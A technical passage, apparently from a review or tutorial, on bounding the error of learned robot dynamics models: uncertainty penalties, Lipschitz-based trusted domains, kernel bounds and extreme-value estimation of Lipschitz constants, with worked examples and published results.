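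But correcting the model also changes which plan the planner chooses. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good plans, if trying a plan reveals how good it is but nothing about the others, then after ten trials the next chosen plan still looks 2.3σ better than it is, and after 100 trials 1.3σ better. Real models generalise from one correction to similar plans, so the overestimate shrinks faster, as it probably did with the missed grasps. The experiment of Parthasarathy and colleagues shows that correcting the model can also fail to help.

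In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained a block-pushing model three times on data from its own planner, with 1,200 new episodes each time. The planner then solved an average of 33.7 of 64 tasks, compared with 60 when it used an exact simulator instead of the model. More search still helped after retraining. When the planner replanned only every four steps, going from two rounds of search to eight raised its successes from 16.8 to 34.2. Its candidates included sensible pushes and small variations on them, which may have kept the search close to the training data.

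The new data also cover only the conditions in which the robot collected them. When Zhang and colleagues made the table slightly more slippery, the number of tasks completed with the learned model fell to between 4 and 23, while it was still 44 to 56 with the exact simulator. Collecting the data also means carrying out plans that fail, which is acceptable in simulation but may not be on a real robot.

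### Keeping the planner near the data

A planner can instead avoid unfamiliar plans from the start. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded trajectories to propose control sequences for a given goal, and used the world model only to choose among them. With 100 proposals to choose from, the robot ended at a distance of 20.2 from its subgoal, closer than gradient search brought it in any number of steps.

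*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a milder restriction. Its planner takes over from a robot-arm controller when a task stops progressing. It searches around the controller's own commands, varying them mainly in combinations that are common in the data. In 3,000 simulated trials, the planner raised the success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 per cent, turning 369 failures into successes but 102 successes into failures. Replacing the data-based variations with generic smooth noise lowered the success rate by 4.7 percentage points on a subset of four tasks. Even with the restriction, the model predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle that the real gripper missed, and the success rate on one task with that bottle fell by a percentage point.

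A limit on the next step alone is not enough to keep a system near its data, because a familiar state can lead inevitably to an unfamiliar one. In the one-dimensional example, the data are equally dense everywhere in [−1, 1], so the state 0.95 passes any reasonable limit on density, but the next state is 1.03, where there are no data. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, describes a constraint that looks ahead. Let E(x, u) be the negative logarithm of the training density, so that rare points have high values. The *Lyapunov density model* G satisfies

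G(x, u) = max{ E(x, u), min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′) }

G is the highest value of E that the system will reach from its current state under the controls that keep that peak lowest. If a planner keeps G below a threshold, the system can stay at or above the corresponding density for the whole trajectory. In the example, the system has no control input and leaves the interval from every starting point except zero, so G is infinite at all those points and the constraint correctly rejects them.

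The threshold is a compromise. In Kang's test with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a loose threshold let the controller exploit the model until the robot fell over, and a strict one made the robot stand still. G depends on the true dynamics f, so in practice a network has to learn G from the same data. The guarantee weakens as the learning errors grow.

Even a perfect density limit would not bound the model error. In the example, the error grows from the centre of the interval to its ends, although the density is the same throughout. Trusted domains, which limit distance to the data instead of data density, also need a separate argument about how large the error is inside them. Jia and colleagues found that a model can also choose badly among plans taken directly from data. They tested 168 new Metaworld tasks. Averaging the 30 most relevant demonstrations and executing the result without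 the model solved 127 of them, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

### Penalising uncertainty

The remaining remedy lets the planner consider any plan but adds a charge for uncertainty:

penalised cost = predicted cost + κ·s

Here s estimates the size of the plan's error, often from ensemble disagreement, and κ sets its weight. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* discusses a stricter version, in which the planner uses the model only where the estimated uncertainty is below a threshold. It assumes that the model is flexible enough for uncertainty to indicate error.

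In the example with familiar and unfamiliar plans, suppose s is the true standard deviation of each plan's error. With 1,000 candidates and κ = 2, the planner picks one of the worse, unfamiliar plans about 2 per cent of the time, down from 67 per cent without the penalty. But if the ensemble's members agree equally closely on both kinds of plan, every plan gets the same penalty and the figure stays at 67 per cent. A penalty based on Khan and Šiljak's ensemble would have done even worse on the slippery floor, because the ensemble's disagreement fell as the error rose.

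The planner also tends to choose plans whose errors the ensemble underestimates, because the penalised cost is too low where s is too small. Calibrating s on held-out plans does not prevent this, because the planner chooses unusual ones. The penalty is safe if, for every plan the planner may consider, κ·s is at least as large as the amount by which the model underestimates the plan's cost. The true cost of each plan is then no higher than its penalised cost, however thoroughly the planner searches. Meeting that condition requires an upper bound on the model error at points where nobody has measured it.

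## Bounding error by distance from the data

An engineer can bound the model error at an unmeasured point by assuming a limit on how fast the error changes between points. This limit is the Lipschitz constant of the error f − g. Each measured error then bounds the errors around it, more loosely the farther away they are. In the formula for accumulated error, L stood for the growth factor of the model g, but from here on it stands for the Lipschitz constant of the error. In the one-dimensional example, the model's growth factor is 1.1, but the error's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.2, because the slopes of f and g never differ by more than that.

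### The bound

Write z for a pair (x, u), and let zᵢ be a data point with measured error eᵢ. The difference between f and g at z equals their difference at zᵢ plus whatever has changed on the way:

f(z) − g(z) = [f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ)] + [(f − g)(z) − (f − g)(zᵢ)]

The first bracket has length eᵢ and the second has length at most L‖z − zᵢ‖. By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

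e(z) ≤ eᵢ + L‖z − zᵢ‖

This holds for every data point, and the smallest of the resulting values is therefore also a bound:

e(z) ≤ minᵢ { eᵢ + L‖z − zᵢ‖ }

Chou and colleagues use this pointwise form, which gives each place its own bound. The nearest data point does not always give the smallest bound, since one slightly farther away may have a much smaller error.

Sometimes a planner needs a single number for a whole region D. Let b be the *covering distance*, the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest data point, and let e_max be the largest error at the data points in D. Every point of D lies within b of a data point whose error is at most e_max, so the error throughout D is at most

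ε = L·b + e_max

Knuth and colleagues illustrate this with a curved one-dimensional system and a straight-line model on the interval [−1, 2]. There L = 0.1919, b = 0.3633 and e_max = 0.1161, so the distance term is 0.070 and ε is 0.186. Even unlimited data could not bring ε below 0.116 without a better model.

This bound holds at every point of D at once, unlike the largest held-out error, so it applies regardless of how many points a planner visits or how it selects them. It can also use training errors, which the statistical guarantee could not, because it treats each eᵢ only as a measured value at a known point.

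Fitting the data too closely can still loosen the bound. A flexible network may bring every eᵢ close to zero while its predictions swing widely between the data points, which raises L. For the oscillating error 0.01·sin(1000u) from the previous section, L is 10, so at a distance of 0.01 from a data point the bound is at least 0.1, ten times the largest actual error. Chou and colleagues therefore train with a penalty on the steepest change in error between pairs of data points.

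The pointwise bound is the smallest that follows from L and the sizes of the measured errors alone. The right-hand side of the formula changes by at most L times the distance between any two points and, if L is valid, equals eᵢ at every data point. The real error could therefore be exactly that large everywhere.

The derivation assumes deterministic dynamics and exact measurements. If a measurement may be off by a known amount, the bound must grow by that amount. L must also be finite, which rules out jumps in the error. A robot that strikes something can change velocity abruptly, so the error of a smooth model fitted across the impact has no finite L there.

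### The constant has to come from the right region

In the running example, f − g is 0.1(sin x − x), and its slope has size 0.1(1 − cos x). On [−1, 1] the slope is steepest at the ends, where it is 0.046. With L = 0.046, the data point at x = 1 gives a bound at x = 3 of

0.0159 + 0.046 × 2 = 0.108

The actual error there is 0.286. On [−3, 3] the steepest slope is 0.199, and with that constant the bound is 0.414, which holds.

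The bound with the smaller constant becomes too low as soon as x passes 1 and leaves the interval, because the error's slope there exceeds 0.046. It stays too low however far the system goes. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) calls an error estimate *distance-aware* if it increases with the distance to the nearest training point. Both bounds in the example are distance-aware, but the one with the smaller constant is too low by a factor of 2.6 at x = 3.

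Data from [−1, 1] cannot establish that L must be 0.199, because the second system from the discussion of held-out error produces the same data. That system runs parallel to the learned model outside the interval, so L = 0.046 is valid for it everywhere. Choosing L therefore requires assuming which of the two systems produced the data.

To measure L on [−3, 3], an engineer has to run the system at states up to 3, which also yields measured errors at those states. The method is therefore good at filling gaps within a sampled region, but it can't extend the bound to a region nobody has sampled. Knuth and colleagues collected separate samples to estimate L, 1,000 for their two-dimensional system and a million for the quadrotor, using a method that the next section explains. Chou and colleagues estimate several other constants too, but only L requires new data from the real system, because they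 can compute the rest from the learned model and controller.

Collecting those samples may be dangerous. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that the trials needed to estimate a Lipschitz constant must themselves be safe. The alternative is to derive L from known physics, such as a limit on how sharply a force can vary with speed.

Physical knowledge usually concerns f rather than the difference f − g. If f and g each have a Lipschitz constant of at most K, then f − g has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2K, and Ataei and colleagues use this for their simplest bound. In the example, K is 1.1, so L is at most 2.2 and the bound at x = 3 is 4.4. This bound is valid but more than ten times as large as the one from the error's own Lipschitz constant.

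### Choosing the trusted domain

Because the bound depends on L, and L depends on the region, the engineer has to choose a region before computing either. Knuth and colleagues use a *trusted domain* D made of balls of radius r around data points, and they find r as follows:

1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training errors, and drop every data point whose error exceeds μ + aσ.
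2. Set r to μ + aσ.
3. Draw a ball of radius r around each remaining point, estimate L over the union of the balls, and compute ε.
4. If L ≥ 1, report failure. If r > ε, accept the domain. Otherwise set r slightly above ε and go back to step 3.

The filter in the first step matters because a single point with a large error raises e_max, and with it ε, for the whole domain. Knuth and colleagues tuned the parameter a by hand, using 3 for the two-dimensional system and 6 for the quadrotor. Dropping a point removes its ball, but the point may still lie in a neighbour's ball, in which case its error still counts towards e_max under their definition.

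The condition r > ε allows for model error. After one step, the real state may be up to ε away from the predicted one. If the predicted state is within r − ε of a data point, the real state is still inside the ball of radius r around that point.

L has to be below 1 because larger balls also raise the covering distance. In the worst case b equals r, so ε = L·r + e_max, and r exceeds ε only if

r > e_max / (1 − L)

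When L is 1 or more, enlarging the balls raises ε at least as fast as r, so r never reaches ε. The estimated L was below 1 for both systems, at 0.118 for the two-dimensional system and 0.216 for the quadrotor. The resulting values of ε were 0.215 and 0.134, respectively.

Applied to the running example with a = 3 and data filling [−1, 1], the procedure stops at once. No error is large enough to be dropped, r starts at 0.018, and ε is 0.017. The trusted domain extends only 0.018 beyond the data on either side. Knuth and colleagues allow a larger radius than the procedure returns, provided that the engineer estimates L again on the larger domain. Here is what that does in the example, using the exact L for each domain:

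| Radius r | Trusted domain | L | Bound ε | Largest true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | [−1.018, 1.018] | 0.047 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | 0.093 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 1 | [−2, 2] | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.109 |
| 2 | [−3, 3] | 0.199 | 0.414 | 0.286 |

All four domains satisfy r > ε and L < 1. After the second row, the bound rises faster than the radius because both the distance and L increase. A planner using the last domain can go much farther than one using the first, but it has to stay about 25 times as far from obstacles.

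Chou and colleagues face the same trade-off with more constraints. Larger balls give the planner more room, but they also raise L and widen the region around the plan that the real robot may occupy. If the balls are too small, the domain may not contain even a narrow version of that region, or it may split into separate pieces with no safe route between them.

They test for separate pieces by treating the data points as a graph and linking any two that are at most r apart. They start from the smallest r that connects the whole graph, after removing isolated points if necessary. This test is stricter than necessary, since two balls of radius r touch when their centres are 2r apart. The strictness is sensible, though, because balls that only just touch leave no room for error where the robot passes from one to the other.

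At this radius they check whether their feedback controller can pull the robot back towards its plan throughout the domain. If it cannot, they reduce r until it can, and the planner must then stay within one piece of the domain unless someone collects more data. If it can, they increase r in steps while the check succeeds. They keep the radius that leaves the most room after subtracting the predicted deviation and the largest feedback correction.

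### How much data a region needs

To cover a whole region closely, the amount of data has to grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, use a standard formula for the number of points that suffices. For a cube with sides of length s in n dimensions and a covering distance of b, it is

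(1 + √n·s / 2b)ⁿ

With s = 2 and b = 0.1, the formula gives 11 points in one dimension, 229 in two and about 275 million in six. In twelve dimensions, the combined number of states and controls in the quadrotor data, it gives 4 × 10¹⁸. A more efficient arrangement than a grid would need fewer points, but the total volume of the balls must be at least that of the cube, which in twelve dimensions requires at least 3 × 10¹⁵ points.

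The same volume argument applies to the quadrotor data of Knuth and colleagues. No matter how they had arranged their nine million points, the covering distance for the full range of states and controls could not have been below 0.32. With their estimate of L, the distance term for that range would be at least 0.07, about half of their ε. Halving the covering distance in twelve dimensions takes 4,096 times as much data, or about 37 billion points. Halving L reduces the distance term by the same amount, so improving the model is usually a better use of effort.

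A trusted domain avoids part of this problem because it includes only the region near the data. Chou and colleagues applied theirs to a simulated 22-dimensional task with a deformable object, for which an even grid with just two values per dimension would have about four million points. The data need to lie along the motions that the task requires, since the planner cannot use the rest of the space.

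### Gaussian-process and kernel bounds

*Gaussian-process regression* also gives an error bound that grows with distance from the data. It returns a prediction m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) at each point. Both depend on a *kernel*, a formula for how closely the function's values at two points are related. A common kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/ℓ²), where the length scale ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. With this kernel, the standard deviation is small near the data and levels off at 1 far from them.

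The standard deviation alone is not a bound. Ataei and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 1,000 samples of a cosine and found that the true curve lay more than three standard deviations from the prediction at 36 per cent of test points. The prediction was very accurate, but s had shrunk even faster than the error. Teutsch and colleagues prove a bound of the form

|f(x) − m(x)| ≤ B·s(x) + noise term

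with a chosen probability, at all points of the region simultaneously. Here f can be any unknown function. In their control experiment it is the part of the dynamics that a known formula leaves out, so it plays the same role as the model error does above.

The constant B is an upper bound on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This norm is large for functions that take large values or vary quickly compared with the length scale. Teutsch and colleagues assume that the engineer knows both the right kernel and a valid B, and they name errors in either as a limitation of all such methods. For well-behaved noise, dimension affects their noise term only mildly, because the term depends on the logarithm of the covering number. The first term is still large when data are sparse, because s(x) is then close to 1 almost everywhere.

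Far from the data, that first term is B. With this kernel, a function with norm at most B never exceeds B, so the bound there adds nothing to the engineer's initial assumption.

The assumption can also fail completely. The error in the running example, 0.1(sin x − x), has no finite norm for the kernel above, whatever the length scale, because functions in that kernel's space must tend to zero when extended to infinity and this one grows without limit. Some other kernels give it a finite norm on [−3, 3], but the engineer would have to know which kernel to pick and then find B for that kernel.

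Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper limit. Several of the formulas use function values at finitely many points, but numerical methods based on them produce lower limits. Guessing a very large B makes the error bound so wide that an algorithm may be unable to do anything, and Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody can say what "very large" means for a particular function.

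They also tested the effect of a wrong norm on *SafeOpt*, an algorithm that improves something like a controller by trying one setting after another. It tries a setting only if a lower bound on the setting's performance is above a safety threshold. They ran it 10,000 times on a function with a norm of 10, aiming for a failure rate of at most 1 per cent. With the correct norm, no run tried an unsafe setting. With the norm set to 2.5, 1,338 runs did. When they replaced the whole factor in front of s(x) with 2, as some published implementations do, 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting.

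Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety on a Lipschitz constant L. If a trial at x returned the value y, with measurement noise of at most E, then the true value at x′ is at least y − E − L‖x − x′‖. The algorithm may try x′ if this lower bound is above the threshold. The bound again follows from the triangle inequality, and it holds with certainty if L and E are correct. Fiedler and colleagues argue convincingly that practitioners can judge a limit on slope much more easily than a limit on a norm, but their method still requires a known L.

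Other researchers estimate the norm from data. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, did so with statistical guarantees and used the estimate to tune controllers in simulation and on a real inverted pendulum. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) infers the norm from how quickly the approximation error falls as samples are added. Every such estimate requires a further assumption about the function, because a narrow bump between the samples can raise the norm without changing the data.

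### K-DAREK, a network with a distance-based bound

Ataei and colleagues build the distance bound into their network, K-DAREK. It has a block of ordinary layers followed by a block of splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces joined at points called knots. During training, they rescale the weights of the ordinary layers to keep that block's Lipschitz constant below a chosen value. They take the knots from the training data, so the network's error at each knot is known.

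Between knots, the bound combines the errors at the nearby knots with a limit on how far the true function can depart from a polynomial, which depends on a Lipschitz constant for one of the function's higher derivatives. The bound also adds the error from the first block, multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of the splines. For smooth functions, this bound can be tighter than the simple bound of 2K times the distance. The guarantee holds if the constants are known, but Ataei and colleagues compute them from the training data.

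They measured what happens when the constant is too low. The network learned 10·cos x from 50 noisy samples, and they counted how often a test value fell outside the bound:

| Constant used, relative to the full estimate | Bound violations | Average bound | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% | 8.98 | 0.583 |
| 50% | 6.6% | 2.32 | 0.582 |
| 10% | 44.5% | 0.52 | 0.582 |

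They attribute the 1.5 per cent in the first row to noise in the test data. The last column is the most useful for an engineer because it hardly changes, so a test of prediction accuracy would not distinguish a network with a sound bound from one whose bound fails almost half the time. The sound bound is also loose, averaging 15 times the typical error.

A second test left out all training data between −3 and 3, a gap that hid most of a bump of height 10. The test was repeated with the bump added to five different background curves. None of the methods tested predicted the bump. K-DAREK's bound contained the true function everywhere in the gap for all five curves. A Gaussian process's bound did so for four, and was 12 to 16 times narrower than K-DAREK's on average. The bounds from two other neural networks designed to be uncertain far from their data missed the true function at 54 to 98 per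 cent of the points.

The test was easier than it looks, because the bump was wide enough for its sides to extend into the data. Its steepest slope is 3.0, and the slope at the edge of the gap is still 2.4, so a constant computed from the training data would be close to the right one. If the bump were a quarter as wide, on a flat background, its steepest slope would be 12, but the slope at the edge of the gap would be practically zero. The constant computed from the training data and the resulting bound would then also be practically zero, even though the true function rose to 10 in the middle.

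The slope between any two samples cannot exceed the true Lipschitz constant L, so the steepest slope in a dataset is a lower limit on L. More samples from the region where the bound has to hold can raise this limit but not lower it. The engineer still has to decide how far above the steepest observed slope to set the estimate of L.

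## Estimating the worst case with extreme value theory

The rarer the steepest slopes are, the further the steepest observed slope is likely to fall below L. Their rarity can't be judged from a single maximum, but it can be estimated from the maxima of many separate batches. If these maxima vary widely, steeper slopes than any observed probably exist. If they cluster just below some value, L is probably close to that value. Extreme value theory uses the distribution of these maxima to estimate L numerically.

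### How far a maximum falls short

The simplest case is a set of numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and an unknown limit γ. The largest of N such numbers falls short of γ by γ/(N + 1) on average. Across many batches of N numbers, the standard deviation of the maxima is almost the same as this shortfall, so we can estimate the shortfall without knowing γ. With γ = 10 and N = 99, the batch maxima average 9.9 and have a standard deviation of about 0.1, which add up to about 10.

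Other distributions need a different multiple of the standard deviation, depending on how they thin out towards the limit. In the running example, the error is steepest at the ends of [−1, 1], where L = 0.0460. The slope between two random points comes within a small distance s of L only if both points lie near the same end, which has probability about 141·s². Such pairs are rare, so the steepest of 100 random slopes averages 0.0388, 16 per cent below L.

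If the probability of an error within s of the upper limit L is proportional to s² for small s, the batch maxima fall short of L by an average of 1.91 times their standard deviation. Here the batch maxima have a mean of 0.0388 and a standard deviation of 0.0036, so the estimate of L is 0.0388 + 1.91 × 0.0036 = 0.0457, which is less than 1 per cent below the true value.

This calculation uses the exact mean and standard deviation. With only 50 batches of 100 pairs, random variation would typically put the estimate off by about 0.0007. The largest of all 5,000 slopes would fall short by about 0.001, which is hardly worse. But that maximum is always too low by an unknown amount, whereas the engineer can calculate how far the estimate may err in either direction and add a margin to cover it.

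The shortfall is a much bigger problem in many dimensions, because a pair gives a nearly maximal slope only if both points lie near the steepest point of the error and the line between them runs in the steepest direction. If the error is smooth and its steepest point is inside an n-dimensional domain, the probability that a pair's slope comes within s of L is proportional to s^β, where β = (3n − 1)/2. Halving the shortfall therefore takes 2^β times as many pairs. That is about 45 times as many for Knuth and colleagues' two-state, two-control test system (n = 4) and about 185,000 times as many for the quadrotor (n = 12). More sampling can't close such a gap, so the engineer has to extrapolate.

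### The theorem and its three families

Let F(w) be the probability that a single random slope is at most w. The largest of N independent slopes is at most w only if all of them are, so its distribution function is F(w)ᴺ. As N grows, the maximum converges to the *endpoint*, the largest value the distribution can produce. To see how it approaches the endpoint, we have to rescale the maximum as N grows, by subtracting a number b_N and dividing by a positive number a_N.

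The *Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem*, which goes back to papers of 1928 and 1943, describes what can appear under this magnification. Suppose there are sequences a_N > 0 and b_N such that

F(a_N·w + b_N)ᴺ → G(w) as N → ∞

where the limit G is a distribution that is not concentrated on a single value. Then, apart from a shift and a change of scale, G belongs to one of three families:

- *Gumbel*: G(w) = exp(−e^(−w)), for all w
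- *Fréchet*: G(w) = exp(−w^(−β)), for w > 0
- *reverse Weibull*: G(w) = exp(−(−w)^β), for w < 0

If the maxima of large batches settle into a stable pattern, it must be one of only three kinds, whatever the original distribution was. The engineer therefore doesn't need to know how the slopes are distributed in general. A few parameters describe the maxima, and the engineer can fit them to data.

The theorem applies only if a limit exists. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023), a road-safety study, notes that the theorem does not guarantee this or specify which family applies. For instance, no limit exists if the error is equally steep throughout some part of the domain, because large batches then almost always contain a pair from that part and return exactly L. This case is harmless because the sample maximum is already correct.

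A Fréchet limit arises only from distributions without an endpoint, so a finite L rules it out. The reverse Weibull follows directly if the probability of coming within s of the endpoint γ is roughly C·s^β for small s, as in the examples above. The probability that all N slopes stay at least s below γ is then

(1 − C·s^β)ᴺ ≈ exp(−N·C·s^β)

Writing w for γ − s and α for (N·C)^(−1/β) gives the form that Knuth and colleagues fit:

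F(w) = exp(−((γ − w)/α)^β) for w < γ, and 1 for w ≥ γ

The endpoint γ is the Lipschitz constant the engineer wants. The scale α measures how far below γ the maxima typically lie, and β describes how quickly the distribution thins out towards γ.

Some distributions with a finite endpoint have a Gumbel limit rather than a reverse Weibull one, as Fraga Alves and Neves (2013) point out in *Estimation of the finite right endpoint in the Gumbel domain*. Their probability near the endpoint falls faster than any power of s. Papers on learned dynamics often assume that a finite maximum implies a reverse Weibull limit. Chou and colleagues, for example, write that the limit must be Weibull if the maximum is finite and the distribution converges, which is slightly too strong. The exception probably matters little in theory, because a smooth error on an ordinary domain follows a power law. In practice,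 though, a reverse Weibull distribution with a large β is hard to tell from a Gumbel distribution, and the argument above gives β = 17.5 for twelve dimensions.

### Two meanings of "location"

Statistical software usually fits a single formula, the *generalised extreme value distribution*, which covers all three families. *Accounting for missing data when modelling block maxima* (2025) gives it with a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ:

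G(w) = exp(−[1 + ξ(w − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The formula applies where the expression in square brackets is positive, and for ξ = 0 it becomes the Gumbel distribution. The sign of ξ determines the family. According to *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022), the upper tail is bounded when ξ is negative, light and exponential when ξ is zero, and heavy when ξ is positive.

When ξ is negative, the bracket shrinks as w increases and reaches zero at

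γ = μ − σ/ξ

This is the endpoint, which lies above μ because ξ is negative. The other two parameters convert as β = −1/ξ and α = −σ/ξ.

The two forms use the name "location" for different parameters. In the three-parameter reverse Weibull form, the location is the endpoint γ. In the general form it is μ, a value in the middle of the observed maxima that 63 per cent of batch maxima exceed. In the running example with batches of 100 pairs, γ is 0.046, but μ is about 0.038. An engineer who took μ for the endpoint would underestimate L by about 18 per cent, and the quality of the fit would not reveal the mistake because both forms fit equally well.

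Wording in the literature can cause this confusion. In *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) fit the general form but write that one can overestimate the maximum "from the location parameter". For details, they refer readers to the 2020 paper, which uses the reverse Weibull form, so the phrase is probably loose wording and not a mistake in their calculations.

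Fitting the general form can show that the assumption of a finite maximum is wrong. When the 2022 team estimated the error's Lipschitz constant from noisy data on three robots, ξ was positive each time (0.62, 0.33 and 0.16), which means that no finite constant exists. A fit restricted to the reverse Weibull family always returns a finite endpoint, so the engineer needs a separate test to reject the fit.

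### From optimisation to learned dynamics

The method predates its use in robotics. Some global optimization algorithms need the Lipschitz constant of the function they optimize, and Wood and Zhang (1996), in *Estimation of the Lipschitz constant of a function*, proposed estimating it from random slopes. They showed that the largest slope in a sample of fixed size approximately follows a reverse Weibull distribution. They fitted that distribution to many such maxima and used its location parameter, the endpoint, as their estimate.

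Their functions had a single input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers with up to 150,528 inputs. Their *CLEVER* score estimates how much an image must change before the classifier assigns it to a different class. If the winning class leads another by a score of m, and that lead has a Lipschitz constant L near the image, no change smaller than m/L can eliminate the lead. The accuracy of the CLEVER score therefore depends on the estimate of L, and later work has criticised the score for this reason.

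Weng and colleagues replaced slopes between pairs with gradients. A gradient gives the steepest slope at a point in any direction, so the method doesn't rely on a random pair happening to lie along the steepest direction. For each image and target class, they drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points nearby and fitted an extreme-value distribution to the largest gradient size from each batch. They also tried the older method on a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs, where it did badly. In one comparison, it implied that images were safe against changes of up to 9.9 on average, but an attack had succeeded with changes averaging 2.4, so it had underestimated L by a factor of roughly four or more. The gradient version gave an average of 1.3.

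Knuth and colleagues applied the method to learned dynamics in 2020. They returned to using slopes between pairs of points, because an engineer can evaluate the true dynamics but cannot differentiate them. The missing gradient matters less in their systems, which have far fewer dimensions than an image, though their quadrotor still has twelve, compared with Wood and Zhang's one. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still describes CLEVER as a way to estimate local Lipschitz constants.

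### The procedure

The 2020 version has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of independent pairs of points, (z₁, z₂), uniformly from the trusted domain, and run the true system at each point.
2. For each pair, compute the slope of the error, ‖(f − g)(z₁) − (f − g)(z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖, and keep only the largest slope in the batch. Repeat both steps for many batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these block maxima by *maximum likelihood*, that is, find the γ, α and β under which the observed maxima would have been most probable.
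4. Compare the fitted distribution with the observed maxima using a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. Report failure if the p-value is below 0.05.
5. Otherwise report L = γ̂ + Φ⁻¹(ρ)·SE, where γ̂ is the fitted endpoint, SE its standard error and ρ the chosen confidence.

The test in step 4 measures the largest gap between the fitted distribution function and the share of observed maxima below each value. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the maxima came from the fitted distribution. A low p-value is a reason to reject the fit, though the fit can still be wrong when the p-value is high.

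In step 5, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts the confidence ρ into a number of standard errors, 1.96 for ρ = 0.975 and 2.33 for ρ = 0.99. If the error in γ̂ is normally distributed, as this step assumes, γ̂ plus 1.96 standard errors is too low in only 2.5 per cent of cases. The fitted endpoint cannot lie below the largest observed slope, because the likelihood would then be zero. Fraga Alves and Neves note that many other endpoint estimators sometimes return a value below the largest observation.

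Larger batches make the reverse Weibull form more accurate, because the theorem concerns infinitely large batches, but with a fixed number of samples they leave fewer maxima to fit. *How long should a block be?* (2026) notes that the best-fitting shape for finite batches can differ from the limiting one and changes slowly as the batches grow. This change is easy to miss because fits at two neighbouring batch sizes may agree closely while both are still some way from the limit.

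The procedure can also estimate the maximum of quantities other than slopes. Chou and colleagues use it to check that their feedback controller works throughout the domain. Knuth and colleagues (2022) apply it to the model error itself. They first train a network w(x, u) to predict an upper limit on the error, then estimate the largest amount by which the error exceeds that limit anywhere in the domain, and add that amount to w. This avoids the problem of noise, because bounded noise makes slopes between close points arbitrarily large but leaves this excess finite. For a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, the amount to add was 0.0075, estimated from 100,000 validation samples.

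### What the samples have to cover

The main drawback is that the method needs data from the true system. Each slope requires running the system at two points, and the points for all the slopes must together cover the whole trusted domain. They need not be evenly spread, since any distribution that reaches every part of the domain gives slopes with the same endpoint. If the sampling misses a part, the fitted endpoint applies only to the rest. In the running example, however many batches are drawn from [−1, 1], they lead to 0.046, not the 0.199 needed on [−3, 3].

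The samples must also be independent, and collecting them on hardware takes a long time. The quadrotor model's time step is a tenth of a second, so a million transitions would take 28 hours of flight even if the drone recorded one at every step, and successive steps would not be independent. For a real palm-sized quadrotor, the 2022 team used recorded flights and kept only some of the time steps, which gave approximately independent samples.

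If each point is used only once, 1,000 points form 500 pairs, enough for perhaps 25 batches of 20. Reusing points allows 499,500 different pairs, but pairs that share a point are not independent, and the standard error in step 5 assumes that the maxima are independent.

### The published fits

Knuth and colleagues report four fits, all with ρ = 0.975:

| System | Samples used to estimate L | Fitted endpoint | Margin | Test p-value | Error bound ε |
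|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.000685 | 0.56 | 0.215 |
| Quadrotor | 1,000,000 | 0.205 | 0.011 | 0.43 | 0.134 |
| Seven-joint arm, no obstacles | 275 | 0.087 | 0.001 | 0.58 | 0.111 |
| Seven-joint arm, with obstacles | 1,696 | 0.156 | 0.010 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

For the two-dimensional system, the margin of 0.000685 is 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.00035, or 0.3 per cent of the endpoint. Adding the margin gives L = 0.1177. The p-value of 0.56 is far above 0.05, so the fit passes. The error bound is then ε = L·b + e_max, as in the previous section. The margin makes up 0.6 per cent of L, so it accounts for at most 0.6 per cent of ε, or about 0.001.

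The quadrotor's L is 0.205 + 0.011 = 0.216, almost twice that of the two-dimensional system. Its ε is still smaller, because ε also depends on how densely the data cover the domain and how well the model fits them. The margin contributes at most 5 per cent of the quadrotor's ε, or 0.007. The standard error is 2.7 per cent of the endpoint, nine times the figure for the two-dimensional system, despite a thousand times as many samples. A likely reason is that the higher dimension leaves the batch maxima farther below the endpoint.

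The first arm model does not fit this explanation. Its standard error is only 0.6 per cent of the endpoint, from 275 samples of a system with at least seven state variables. Its data come from an expert's trajectories and small variations on them, so the domain may be narrow and the slopes in it similar. Even so, 275 points make only 137 separate pairs, and a handful of batch maxima can hardly determine three parameters that precisely. The standard error measures uncertainty in the endpoint on the assumption that the reverse Weibull form is correct and the batches are large enough for it to hold.

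For the same reason, higher confidence appears to require little extra margin. Raising ρ from 0.975 to 0.999 for the quadrotor would increase the margin from 0.011 to 0.017 and L from 0.216 to only 0.222. Protecting against a poor fit would require a much larger margin than the formula gives, and the formula cannot be used to calculate how much larger.

### Combining confidences

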